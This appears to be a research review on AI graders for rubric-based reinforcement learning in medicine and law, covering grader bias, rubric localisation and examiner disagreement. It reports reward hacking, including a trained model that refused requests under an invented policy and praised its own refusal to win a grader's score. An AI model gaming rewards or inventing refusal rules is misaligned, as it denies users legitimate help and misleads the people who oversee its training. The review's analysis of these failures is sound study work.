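Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of a grader's bias by adding one deliberately. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench twice, once normally and once with a bonus for answers that contained self-praise. The model's HealthBench score started at 42.8, and it rose to 47.4 with normal training but fell to 36.1 with the bonus. Across their experiments, models found a bias sooner when the rewarded habit already tended to occur in good answers. Models might therefore quickly find a grader's bias toward disclaimers, which careful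 medical answers often contain.

### Limiting the damage

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns points every time. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair.

In their medical runs without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on difficult HealthBench questions, as judged by a stronger grader, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising, to 72%. Using dropout to remove about half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 23.2% to 26.2%. But the larger model's peak hardly changed (31.5% with dropout), so stopping its training near the peak would have worked about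 as well.

Finding that moment usually takes a stronger grader, and the one Yang and colleagues used cost 20 times as much as the training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the three-model panel's score.

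Neither remedy adds a criterion that the rubric's author left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changes the rubrics themselves, using what it calls protocol-level rubrics, but a language model again generates the dimensions used to score answers.

### Training without a grader

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) removes the grader from training. The method relies on the fact that a model does much better when it can see the rubric. With the rubric in its prompt, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on medical questions rose from 33% to 78%.

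The model first answers a question without the rubric. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the question, the rubric and the answer so far, and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training reduces the average gap between the two sets of probabilities:

```
loss = (1/T) · Σ D( π(· | x, y_1, ..., y_(t-1)),  π0(· | x, rubric, y_1, ..., y_(t-1)) )
```

As before, π is the model in training, π0 is the original model and T is the number of tokens. D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The model gets guidance on every token instead of one score for the whole answer, and it can't exploit a grader's mistakes because no grader is used.

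This method raised scores by an average of 6.1 points across four models and two medical tests, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. GRPO needed about a million grading calls on the medical data, while the new method needed none. With a stronger grader, GRPO matched the new method in medicine and beat it in science, so the new method's main advantage is its lower cost.

Training without a grader may also add fewer errors than GRPO. In an AI-run check of HealthBench answers, the original model made 15.8 medical claims per answer, of which 30.5% were false. After GRPO it made 38.4 claims, of which 45.1% were false, and after training without a grader it made 25.8, of which 35.1% were false. That is very roughly 5 false claims per answer for the original model, 17 after GRPO and 9 after training without a grader. False claims still increased without a grader, perhaps because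 the frozen copy was following the same kind of rubric, with the same emphasis on including things.

### What changed when the rubrics moved to Japan

Both training methods use the rubric as written. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan to test how much a rubric depends on where its authors practise. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes, a specialist revised each case, and two other physicians reviewed it. The team allotted an hour of physicians' time to each case.

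Some changes were simple substitutions, such as emergency numbers and the names of support services. Others replaced one professional standard with another. In one case, the adapted rubrics use a different form of the blood thinner heparin. They also use the Japanese hypertension society's blood-pressure stages instead of the American Heart Association's, so an American and a Japanese doctor may classify the same reading differently and both be following their guidelines correctly.

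Specialists accepted GPT-5.5's proposals for 80.7% of criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Hisada and colleagues observe that the AI mostly added detail, while physicians changed weights and split or removed criteria. But GPT-5.5 was instructed not to make the kinds of changes the physicians made, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have.

A consultation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, shows how the changes affected scores. One criterion in the translated rubric gave 9 points for telling the user to call Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers from 18 models met it, but 48 met the adapted version, which asked for Japan's emergency number, 119. The score of one unchanged answer from Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84. Training on the translated rubric would have rewarded a model for giving Brazilian phone numbers to people in Japan with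 chest pain.

Such problems had little effect on overall scores. The models' average rose by only 0.027, and their ranking stayed much the same. But for identical conversations, 17.7% of verdicts changed on reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked an unchanged criterion again. Errors that cancel out in a ranking can still harm training, because the reward depends on the verdicts for each question.

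### Whose standard the rubric applies

Differences in practice between countries are easy to spot, but differences between colleagues in one hospital are harder to see once a rubric exists, because its author has already chosen between their views. A doctor who would give the man with acidosis a different first dose, or treat the cause before giving any bicarbonate, would lose the same point as one who made an arithmetic error. In Gunjal and colleagues' method, whoever wrote the reference answer made that choice first, and then GPT-4o did, by selecting what to call essential.

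Rubrics sometimes preserve disagreement by accident. Hisada and colleagues found contradictory criteria in HealthBench. They attribute these to several physicians contributing to the same rubric without reconciling their entries. One rubric awarded 7 points for advising that a medication be stopped and deducted 10 for the same advice. An answer that gave this advice would lose 3 points overall, so the physician who chose the larger number would prevail. Correcting such a rubric makes it usable, but also removes a sign that the physicians may have disagreed.

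Training makes the psychiatrists' disagreement even harder to see. If a rubric includes the strict psychiatrist's requirement that a chatbot say it is an AI, the model will soon do so in every answer. All 16 answers in each group then meet the criterion, so it no longer affects their advantages, and the scores don't show that another psychiatrist thought the statement unnecessary.

Having two doctors write separate rubrics for the same question would reveal such differences. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) did this for AI-written clinical notes. It accepted a rubric only if, over repeated scoring, every score for its author's favorite note was higher than every score for the author's least favorite. This test confirms that a rubric captures its author's view, but not that a colleague would share it. To find disagreements, a developer could score the same answers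 with both rubrics and flag the questions on which the rankings differ.

Hisada and colleagues allowed half an hour to adapt each rubric. At that rate, two rubrics for each of Gunjal and colleagues' questions would take about 20,000 hours. A random sample of 500 questions would take 500 hours and would be large enough to estimate how often the choice of rubric author changes which answer scores highest.

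## An AI grader tuned on a few physicians' scores

The AI graders in the rubric experiments were general-purpose language models, and each applied the rubric in its own way. A developer can instead tune a grader on physicians' scores until it applies the rubric roughly as they do. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) did this with PrecepTron, a 32-billion-parameter grader that scores written clinical reasoning. For each task, they tuned it on answers to between 2 and 46 cases.

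### Graders that had only the rubric

Buckley and colleagues gathered 9,217 physician scores, mostly from published studies, into a dataset called GRAND-ROUNDS. Eleven physicians had scored 5,250 answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The experiments used five tasks. PrecepTron was never tested on a case it had been trained on.

One task uses diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and another uses real emergency cases from a Boston hospital. Both use a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 means the list of possible diagnoses includes the correct one. The other three tasks have longer rubrics. The most demanding awards up to 19 points for proposing diagnoses, giving evidence for and against them, and choosing next steps.

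A grader's score counts as agreeing with the physicians' score if the two are within 1 point on the short scale, or within 10% of the maximum on the longer rubrics. The table shows the percentage of scores that agree, and the first column of figures shows how often physicians agreed with one another.

| Task | Physicians | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Untuned Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron |
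|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM puzzles | 92 | 74 | 83 | 87 | 82 | 92 |
| 19-point diagnostic cases | 67 | 28 | 68 | 30 | 46 | 61 |
| Treatment decisions | 95 | 84 | 80 | 71 | 72 | 80 |
| Consultation notes | 77 | 82 | 78 | 75 | 76 | 81 |
| Emergency cases | 88 | 91 | 86 | 87 | 87 | 91 |

None of the three frontier models matched the physicians' scores on all five tasks, and the models' scores also differed from one another. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini gave the answers an average of 74% of the points, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. Claude gave the lowest scores of the three on the NEJM puzzles but the highest on the emergency cases. All three models now have successors, which may do better.

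These figures partly overstate the problem for training. A grader that scored every answer 15 points out of 100 lower than the physicians did would never agree with them under the 10% rule. But GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so the grader's scores would have the same effect on training as the physicians'. The harm comes when a grader ranks answers to the same question differently from the physicians, which percentage agreement doesn't measure.

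### How the tuning works

PrecepTron starts from the open model Qwen3-32B and uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged. A language model's weights are arranged in large grids called matrices. LoRA adds a correction to a matrix W, built from two much thinner matrices, B and A:

```
W' = W + (α / r) · B · A
```

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, then B has 5,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 5,000 columns. PrecepTron uses r = 16, so training adjusts 160,000 numbers for that matrix instead of 25 million. The scaling factor α is 32, which doubles the correction. Buckley and colleagues suggest that a short training run of this kind keeps the model close to its starting point, so it is less likely to memorise its few examples.

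The corrections for one rubric form an adapter, a small add-on to the base model. During training, the model takes the rubric and an answer as input and learns to predict the physicians' score. If several physicians scored an answer without agreeing on a final score, Buckley and colleagues picked one of their scores at random.

Most of the answers were good, so a grader could do fairly well by always predicting a high score. To prevent this, Buckley and colleagues grouped the training answers by whether their scores fell in the low, middle or high third of the scale. They then repeated answers in the smaller groups until each group matched the largest or reached five times its original size, whichever came first. A set with 80 high, 15 middle and 5 low scores would become 80, 75 and 25.

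Without this balanced resampling, kappa on the consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, although percentage agreement fell only from 79% to 77%. This kappa is quadratic-weighted, so a 2-point disagreement counts four times as much as a 1-point one. Resampling made little difference to kappa on the other four tasks, and percentage agreement on three of them was 2 to 4 points higher without it.

### What tuning gained

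Tuning raised agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 percentage points. The largest gain, from 46% to 61%, was on the 19-point rubric, where PrecepTron learned from 93 scored answers to two cases. It still agreed with physicians less often than Gemini did, and the test covered only four other cases.

PrecepTron matched or exceeded the physicians in percentage agreement on three tasks, but its kappa scores were less favourable on two of them. On emergency cases, tuning raised agreement from 87% to 91% but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60. On consultation notes, PrecepTron's kappa was 0.80 in the main results, close to the physicians' 0.83, but averaged 0.72 over three training runs.

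Prompting was less reliable than tuning. Adding five scored examples to Qwen3-32B's prompt lowered its agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%, and a program that searches for better prompts lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%. Buckley and colleagues didn't try either method on the frontier models, which might make better use of examples.

PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies when it rescored their answers. One finding was that GPT-4 did at least as well as physicians working with their usual resources. This is good evidence that PrecepTron can compare groups, but a reward depends on individual scores.

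### Swapping one panel for another

An adapter is separate from the base model, so a developer could keep one for each panel of physicians. Buckley and colleagues propose, but have not tested, replacing generalists' preferences with specialists' or adapting a national test with scores from local doctors. For a new task they recommend 50 to 100 scored answers, with at least two physicians scoring each. With two physicians per answer, a second panel would need only 100 to 200 more scores. A developer could also look for disagreement between two panels by comparing their adapters, as with merged reward models. Adapters tuned on random halves of one panel's scores would serve as a control.

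However, balanced resampling could distort a panel's standard. Rater C, the strict psychiatrist, gave 332 of 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. If the other 28 scores were all in the top third of the scale, resampling would increase them to 140, and the grader might give high marks more often than Rater C did.

A grader that matches its panel perfectly can still be wrong. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits its panel's biases and that reproducing a study's results doesn't test whether the study's standard was right. The training data contain only the physicians' scores, not the reasons they disagreed, so the grader learns a mistake that most of the panel shares just as it learns a sound clinical rule.

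In one case, a 70-year-old woman had a racing heart and fatigue, and GPT-5 listed an overactive thyroid and two heart rhythm disorders as possible diagnoses. She had an abnormal passage between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. PrecepTron gave GPT-5's list 5 out of 5, the score for a list that includes the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues call this a borderline judgment and suggest that PrecepTron may have learned leniency from the physicians.

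### High scores from the first few words

GPT-5 had received only the first 20 tokens of that woman's case. Buckley and colleagues gave it progressively longer openings of cases and used PrecepTron to score its answers. To rule out memorisation, they chose cases that had never been online and NEJM puzzles published after GPT-5's training data ended.

With 50 tokens or fewer (about 40 words), GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of the NEJM puzzles and put it first for 12%. A full case presentation typically has about 1,600 tokens. On the 19-point rubric, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the points on all four test cases within 50 tokens. One patient, a woman with worsening fatigue, had pernicious anaemia, which is caused by a lack of vitamin B12, but GPT-5 suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression. Its answer still scored above 80% because the rubric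 mainly rewards the quality of the reasoning.

Some of this is real skill at recognising patterns, and some may be leniency in PrecepTron. Some of the treatment questions also contain important clinical details. But a model trained to maximise these scores could earn most of the reward before reading the test results. Training would therefore do little to teach it to revise a first impression. In doctors, failing to do so is a well-known diagnostic error called premature closure.

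Buckley and colleagues recommend giving models information in stages and crediting them for updating their views. Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *ResidencyRL*, trained a Google model in simulated consultations that require something similar. In one, a woman's lips are swollen because of her blood-pressure drug, which she names only if the model asks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the true diagnosis and scored the model's conclusion and its questions. In consultations with deliberately difficult patients, training reduced the rate of missed warning signs from 45.5% to 31.5%, as judged by the same grading system. Clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases.

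### Using a tuned grader as a reward

No published work appears to use PrecepTron, or another language model tuned on so few physicians' scores, as a reward. Other medical projects use general models as graders without such tuning. *MedUPS* (2026), for example, trains a model on uncommon cases with DeepSeek-Chat as the grader.

The closest precedent is a simpler kind of grader in radiology. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several automatic metrics as rewards for writing reports. RadCliQ, a formula fitted to radiologists' error counts, gave the best results on four of seven evaluation measures. Another reward, RadGraph-F1, led the model to write very short reports.

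*An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model built from criteria written by five psychiatrists and from 18,569 question-and-answer pairs based on journal articles. Training against it raised Qwen3-8B's score on difficult multiple-choice questions from 28.3% to 32.4%, slightly above senior medical students' 30.9%. Three clinicians then compared explanations from the original and trained models. Excluding ties on either side, the clinicians' and reward model's rankings matched every time on clarity but only 71.7% of the time on clinical accuracy.

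Even that 71.7% may overstate the grader's skill. The clinicians found fewer clinical errors in the trained model's explanations on 49% of questions and more on 22%, so a rule that always picked the trained model would have agreed with them on about 69% of the questions where they saw a difference.

A grader can also match its panel closely and still fail as a reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this on general requests, with GPT-OSS-120B in place of a human panel. They tuned smaller graders on about 164,000 of its scores, far more than any physician panel could supply. One grader, which scored without reasoning first, agreed with GPT-OSS-120B at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88. Models trained against this grader eventually earned high scores from it while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell.

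A smaller grader that reasoned before scoring had a slightly lower alpha, 0.86, but models trained against it did earn high scores from GPT-OSS-120B. One of them did so by refusing requests, citing an invented policy against them, and adding a note praising the refusal. These answers also scored well on a public test with a different AI grader, so a second AI grader may not catch such answers.

The reasoning graders led to high scores from GPT-OSS-120B only if they had also learned from that model's written reasoning. PrecepTron was trained only on scores, which makes it more like the graders that failed. Physicians could write a sentence or two explaining each score, but it is untested whether a few dozen explanations would make a grader harder to exploit.

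### Favouritism and the reluctance to abstain

The German study *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, July 2026) looked at two other weaknesses of AI graders. Five language models answered 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from medical students' flashcards. Ten physicians and nine AI graders marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. The resulting benchmark is called MedQADE.

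The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict, compared with an average of 0.709 between a single physician and the majority of the other nine. Gemini therefore did about as well as a single physician without any tuning, though short factual answers are easier to mark than clinical reasoning.

Five of the graders had also answered the questions. Four of them marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than graders from other model families did. The exception, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct 4 points less often. Most graders also favoured answers from related models. This may be because a model that would give a wrong answer also accepts it when grading, rather than because it favours familiar wording. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic favouritism in Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, which are much stronger than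 most of the German study's graders. A developer who used PrecepTron to train another Qwen model would still need to check for favouritism.

The physicians abstained more often on harder questions, with their median rate rising from 2.7% on the easiest group to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine AI graders abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained in 19,000 judgments each. Philipp and colleagues caution that abstaining more often would help only if graders did so on the answers they were likely to misgrade.

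PrecepTron must score every answer, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible scores before giving one might still contain some information about disagreement. If physicians often split between 2 and 5 on a certain kind of answer, training on randomly chosen scores could teach PrecepTron to give both a substantial probability. Buckley and colleagues ran it on a setting that reports only the most likely score, which hides such a split. Liu and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, which would turn an even split between 2 and 5 into 3.5. A developer could instead send answers with widely spread probabilities to a physician. GRAND-ROUNDS contains many answers scored by two or more physicians, so a developer could use it to check whether the probabilities are more spread out where physicians disagreed.

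## AI graders and divided law examiners

When a panel of experts is split, a grader that learns from their scores has no single standard to match. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* looked at what AI graders do when experts disagree. In early 2026, 42 Thai law students and practitioners sat a mock bar examination with three essay questions. The organisers added answers from eight language models without telling the examiners. Three examiners trained by Thailand's Bar Council and 26 AI graders then scored the same 15 answers, five to each question. Every examiner and AI grader had the question, the official grading rule, the reference answer and the candidate's essay, and none saw another's score.

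### The missing provision

The examiners disagreed over a question about whether a company must pay for goods ordered by its former directors. In the question, Jipatha Electricals replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it when two of the former directors ordered 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The seller wants Jipatha to pay.

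According to the reference answer, Jipatha must pay. A company can normally rely on a registered change of directors, but Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code makes an exception when the other party acted in good faith. One candidate reached the right conclusion and explained that outsiders couldn't be presumed to know of an unpublished change. This reasoning is close to the idea behind the exception, but the candidate never cited Section 1023/1, which is decisive in the reference answer.

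The grading rule gives a range of marks for each combination of conclusion and reasoning:

| Reasoning | Right conclusion | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | – |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | – |

The rule doesn't explain how to classify reasoning that omits the decisive provision. Examiner A considered the reasoning unusable and gave the essay 1 out of 10, while Examiners B and C considered it good and gave 7 and 8. Even B, who had written the reference answer to this question, didn't think the omission was fatal.

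The choice between these readings would affect what a model learns in training. Under A's reading, this essay ranks below one that reasons well to the wrong conclusion, while under B and C's it ranks far above. A reward based on A's scores would therefore push a model more toward citing its authority, and one based on B's and C's would push it more toward getting the result right.

### How the AI graders scored it

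On the ten answers to the other two questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 among the examiners and also 0.75 among three leading AI graders (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro). On the five answers to the refrigerator question, alpha was 0.68 among the AI graders and −0.34 among the examiners, who agreed less than chance would predict. Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 among the AI graders and 0.36 among the examiners.

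The study's summary describes all five refrigerator answers as splitting the examiners in the same way, with one score of 1 or 2 and two scores between 6 and 8. Its full list of scores shows this split on only three:

| Contested answer | A | B | C | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

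Without these three answers, the examiners' alpha rises to 0.73, close to the AI graders' 0.79.

Of the 26 AI graders, 22 averaged at least 5 on the contested answers, which the study counts as in or near the majority's range. Sixteen of those 22 averaged between 6 and 8. Of the other four, three averaged just under 5. The fourth, GPT-5.4 Nano, came closest to Examiner A with an average of 2.33, but it gave one of the three answers 5.5. No AI grader consistently reproduced A's reading, whatever its size, price or maker. Exam performance made no difference either. Claude 4.6 Opus had scored 20 out of 30 as a candidate and Grok 4.1 Fast only 8, but both gave the contested answers an average of 6 or more.

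Some of the 22 graders matched the majority's scores but applied a different standard. The three leading graders mostly classified the reasoning as "acceptable", a category that neither side had used for the first answer. GPT-5.4 Mini gave 7.5 or 8 each time because it rewarded a correct conclusion almost regardless of the reasoning.

### Majority or leniency

The Thai study argues that developers who choose an AI grader for its agreement with a panel will end up with the majority's reading. The examiners' scores support this. Their average on the first contested answer was 5.3, so a grader that copied Examiner A would be 4.3 points off, one that copied B would be 1.7 off, and one that gave 5.5 would be 0.2 off. Across the three contested answers, Claude's scores were on average 0.9 points from the examiners' average, compared with 1.6 for B, 2.1 for C and 3.7 for A.

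A developer who picked the closest grader would therefore reject A's standard without deciding that it was wrong. Testing on more answers of this kind wouldn't help, since each would count against a grader that applied A's standard. LegalRewardBench has a similar problem, because its filter favours answer pairs on which most people with legal training would agree.

But nobody had selected these 26 graders for their agreement with the examiners, so selection can't have caused most of them to lean towards the majority, although it would reinforce that lean. Leniency is another possible cause, because the majority on this question was also the lenient side.

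*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading law exams, describes a Polish case that suggests an AI grader was too lenient. The grader had the official committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis for a public procurement law exam, yet it gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

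If leniency is the cause, AI graders should side with a lenient minority when most examiners are strict, so a question that divides examiners this way would distinguish the two explanations. But AI graders aren't always lenient. The one in *Beyond Case Law* failed many answers that people had accepted.

### Why agreement among AI graders proves little

AI graders can agree on what is probably a mistake. One example outside the refrigerator question is an answer about a partnership's debts. Examiners B and C treated its conclusion as wrong and gave the answer 4 and 3, while A gave it 0. All three leading AI graders accepted the conclusion as right, although they had the reference answer.

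Agreement is good evidence only if the graders' errors are largely independent. A standard formula estimates how many independent graders a panel is worth:

```
effective number = k / (1 + (k - 1) · ρ)
```

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI graders, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once.

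Choosing models from different developers doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI graders provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors. Both papers used items with known answers, but the contested Thai essays have no agreed score. Even a unanimous verdict from AI graders on those essays would show only that the graders tend to read the rule the same way.

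Some of the AI graders' agreement came from the shared materials. Without the grading rule, the alpha of the three leading graders fell from 0.77 to 0.57. With the rule but without the reference answer, it fell to 0.47. They still agreed with one another more than the examiners did when given the full materials.

A developer might have a language model fill a gap in a grading rule. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five AI graders. They identified the criteria on which the graders disagreed most and had another model rewrite them. Rewriting these criteria increased agreement among the graders more than rewriting arbitrary ones did, but it didn't detectably change the graders' agreement with expert ratings. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

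The missing information may be in the experts' heads. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI graders tended to err in the same direction when a criterion's meaning appeared to depend on conventions that human raters knew but that weren't in the text. The Thai examiners learned what counts as "good" reasoning from their training and experience, since the grading rule doesn't define it. A language model that rewrites the rule can only guess at that convention, and it has no basis for choosing which examiner's version to use.

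### How far to trust the Thai result

The split involves one question, three examiners and three of the 15 answers. The 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, and the interval for the gap between the AI graders and the examiners runs from 0.03 to 0.76. Many Thai examiners may grade as Examiner A does, or Examiner A may be the only one.

The examiners also hadn't compared their standards before grading. The organisers deliberately skipped that step because it would have hidden the differences they wanted to measure, so nobody knows whether A would have kept to the strict reading after a short conversation with B, who wrote the reference answer.

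The study presents the split as two legitimate readings of the rule, applied to facts that everyone saw the same way, but the written comments raise some doubt about this. On the first contested answer, A objected to the missing provision. On the second, A objected that the candidate had overlooked the difference between registering the change of directors and publishing it, while GPT-5.4 Pro credited the same essay with discussing that difference. Claude also credited the essay with relying on Section 1023/1, but Gemini noted that the essay doesn't name it. Anyone could settle these points by rereading the essay, so part of the disagreement may be error.

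Nagl explains that German law lets each examiner set their own standard for a task, provided they apply it equally to every script. Under that rule, A and B could both be grading properly, even though a candidate's mark would depend on which of them read the paper. If a training reward applied A's standard to some answers and B's to others at random, the model would have no consistent reason to cite the provision or leave it out.

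### Replacing an examiner in Germany and Switzerland

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement on a wider range of legal questions, using 45 solutions to 15 German exam cases. People wrote 15 of the solutions unaided and 15 with AI help, and language models wrote the rest. Three reviewers scored each solution out of 100 without knowing who had written it. On average, the highest and lowest scores for the same solution were 23.9 points apart. A gap of that size could turn a fail at 45 into a comfortable pass at 69.

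The scores from the main AI grader, GPT-5.4-mini, correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average. They were on average 0.01 points lower than the reviewers' scores, so the grader showed no sign of being lenient overall.

Nagl and Mayrhofer's team also tested whether an AI grader could stand in for one of the reviewers. One version of this substitution test used the grade given by the person who wrote the exam case as the standard. It compared how close each of the five reviewers and the AI grader came to that grade on the solutions that reviewer had scored. To pass, the AI grader had to match or beat at least half of the reviewers, with a small allowance in its favour because it costs less. It succeeded against three of the five on solutions written by people, with or without AI help, and against none on solutions written by AI.

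The failure matters for training because a reward has to score AI-written answers. The small sample may partly explain it. Each reviewer scored about nine AI-written solutions on average, too few to establish a win unless the AI grader was clearly better. The small sample also makes the pass uncertain, since its success rate of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.95. But the grader's correlation with the reviewers was also lower on AI-written solutions, at 0.64, and all six AI graders that Nagl and colleagues tried did worse on them in the substitution test. The problem is probably real, though its size is unclear.

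*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger result for AI graders. Three experts with Swiss law degrees scored 50 answers to university law exam questions from 0 to 10. An AI panel of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B also scored each answer, using the lowest of the three models' scores. The paper compares each expert with the panel by how close their scores came to the average of the other two experts' scores. The panel was closer than the first expert on 36 of the 50 answers, the second on 34 and the third on 37.

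This test favours middling scores, as the first contested Thai answer shows. Suppose an AI grader gives it 5.5:

| Examiner left out | Average of the other two | Examiner's distance | AI grader's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (gave 1) | 7.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| B (gave 7) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| C (gave 8) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The AI grader beats all three examiners with a score that none of them would give. The test gives this result whether the examiners differ because of random errors, which averaging would reduce, or because they apply different standards, which averaging would obscure.

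A panel's average grade is also easier to match than a single examiner's. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. The reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. If an AI grader agrees with a panel's average better than the panel's members agree with one another, the reason may therefore just be that the average is more reliable than a single member's grades.

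The experts in Fan and colleagues' study probably graded in largely similar ways, since their scores had an average correlation of 0.70, but the paper doesn't report whether they split into groups with different standards. In a separate check of individual models, the largest gaps between AI and human scores came on answers where the experts disagreed most. Taking the lowest score from several AI graders consistently worked better than using one grader, which suggests that the individual graders were often too generous.

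### Rubrics taken from court judgments

Lawyers can agree much more closely when a court has already decided the points they are checking. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIT, a dataset built from 24,406 Korean court judgments. A language model broke each judgment into a tree of issues, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each. In one case, a family claimed on an insurance policy after a death. The court had to decide whether the death was an accident, which depended on whether its cause was sudden, fortuitous and external.

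The language model being graded reads the facts and predicts the outcome. It earns up to 10 points: 5 for the right final order, up to 2 for raising the issues the court considered and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them. When two groups of licensed lawyers graded the same 44 predictions this way, their agreement (alpha) was 0.87. The GPT and Gemini graders' agreement with the lawyers was 0.62 to 0.74, and a small open model's was 0.20.

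Lee and colleagues had removed cases about matters left to the judge's discretion, such as the length of a prison sentence. The lawyers also didn't have to decide whether the court was right. A prediction that accepted the losing side's argument could earn points for raising the issue but none for its conclusion, even if many lawyers would have found the argument persuasive. The 0.87 therefore shows that lawyers can reliably compare an answer with a judgment, which is easier than agreeing on what the judgment should have been.

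Lee and colleagues examined the errors of an AI grader that was more lenient than the lawyers. It gave credit for legal concepts that were similar to, but different from, the required one. This is further evidence that leniency, rather than deference to a majority, may explain the Thai scores.

Lee and colleagues then used the LEGIT score as a reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's final orders and its conclusions on individual issues became more accurate, but it raised fewer of the issues that the court had considered, even though raising them earned points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid subtle issues because reasoning wrongly about an issue harms later conclusions more than omitting it. A client would then get a more accurate prediction but less warning about issues that could decide the case.

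### Why the results differ

Graders agree most when somebody has already made the hard decisions. In LEGIT, a court had decided every issue and Lee and colleagues had set the point values. The German and Swiss graders had reference answers but still had to judge how heavily to penalize each fault. In Thailand, the reference answer identified the decisive provision, but nobody had set the penalty for omitting it, and the graders disagreed over that penalty.

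Two experiments that changed the criteria while keeping other things fixed support this explanation. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five AI graders and three people scored the same items on several criteria. On a criterion that graders could verify, the AI graders agreed with people 88% as much as the people agreed with each other. On two subjective criteria, the figures were 58% and 66%. *GradeLegal* (2026) tested AI graders on German student law exams with and without a sample solution and a grading scheme. According to Nagl, having both raised GPT-5's agreement with human graders, measured by weighted kappa, from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. However, the same materials lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

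A yes-or-no criterion on whether the essay cites Section 1023/1 could make the Thai graders agree too. But the dispute would then be about points, as with the psychiatrists' disclaimers, and the Bar Council would still have to decide whether to deduct two points or nine for the omission.

Before settling on one weight, a developer could keep each examiner's scores separate and check which examiner an AI grader resembles on the contested answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) similarly recommends comparing an AI grader with the whole spread of human ratings instead of a single verdict when a task's instructions leave room for interpretation.

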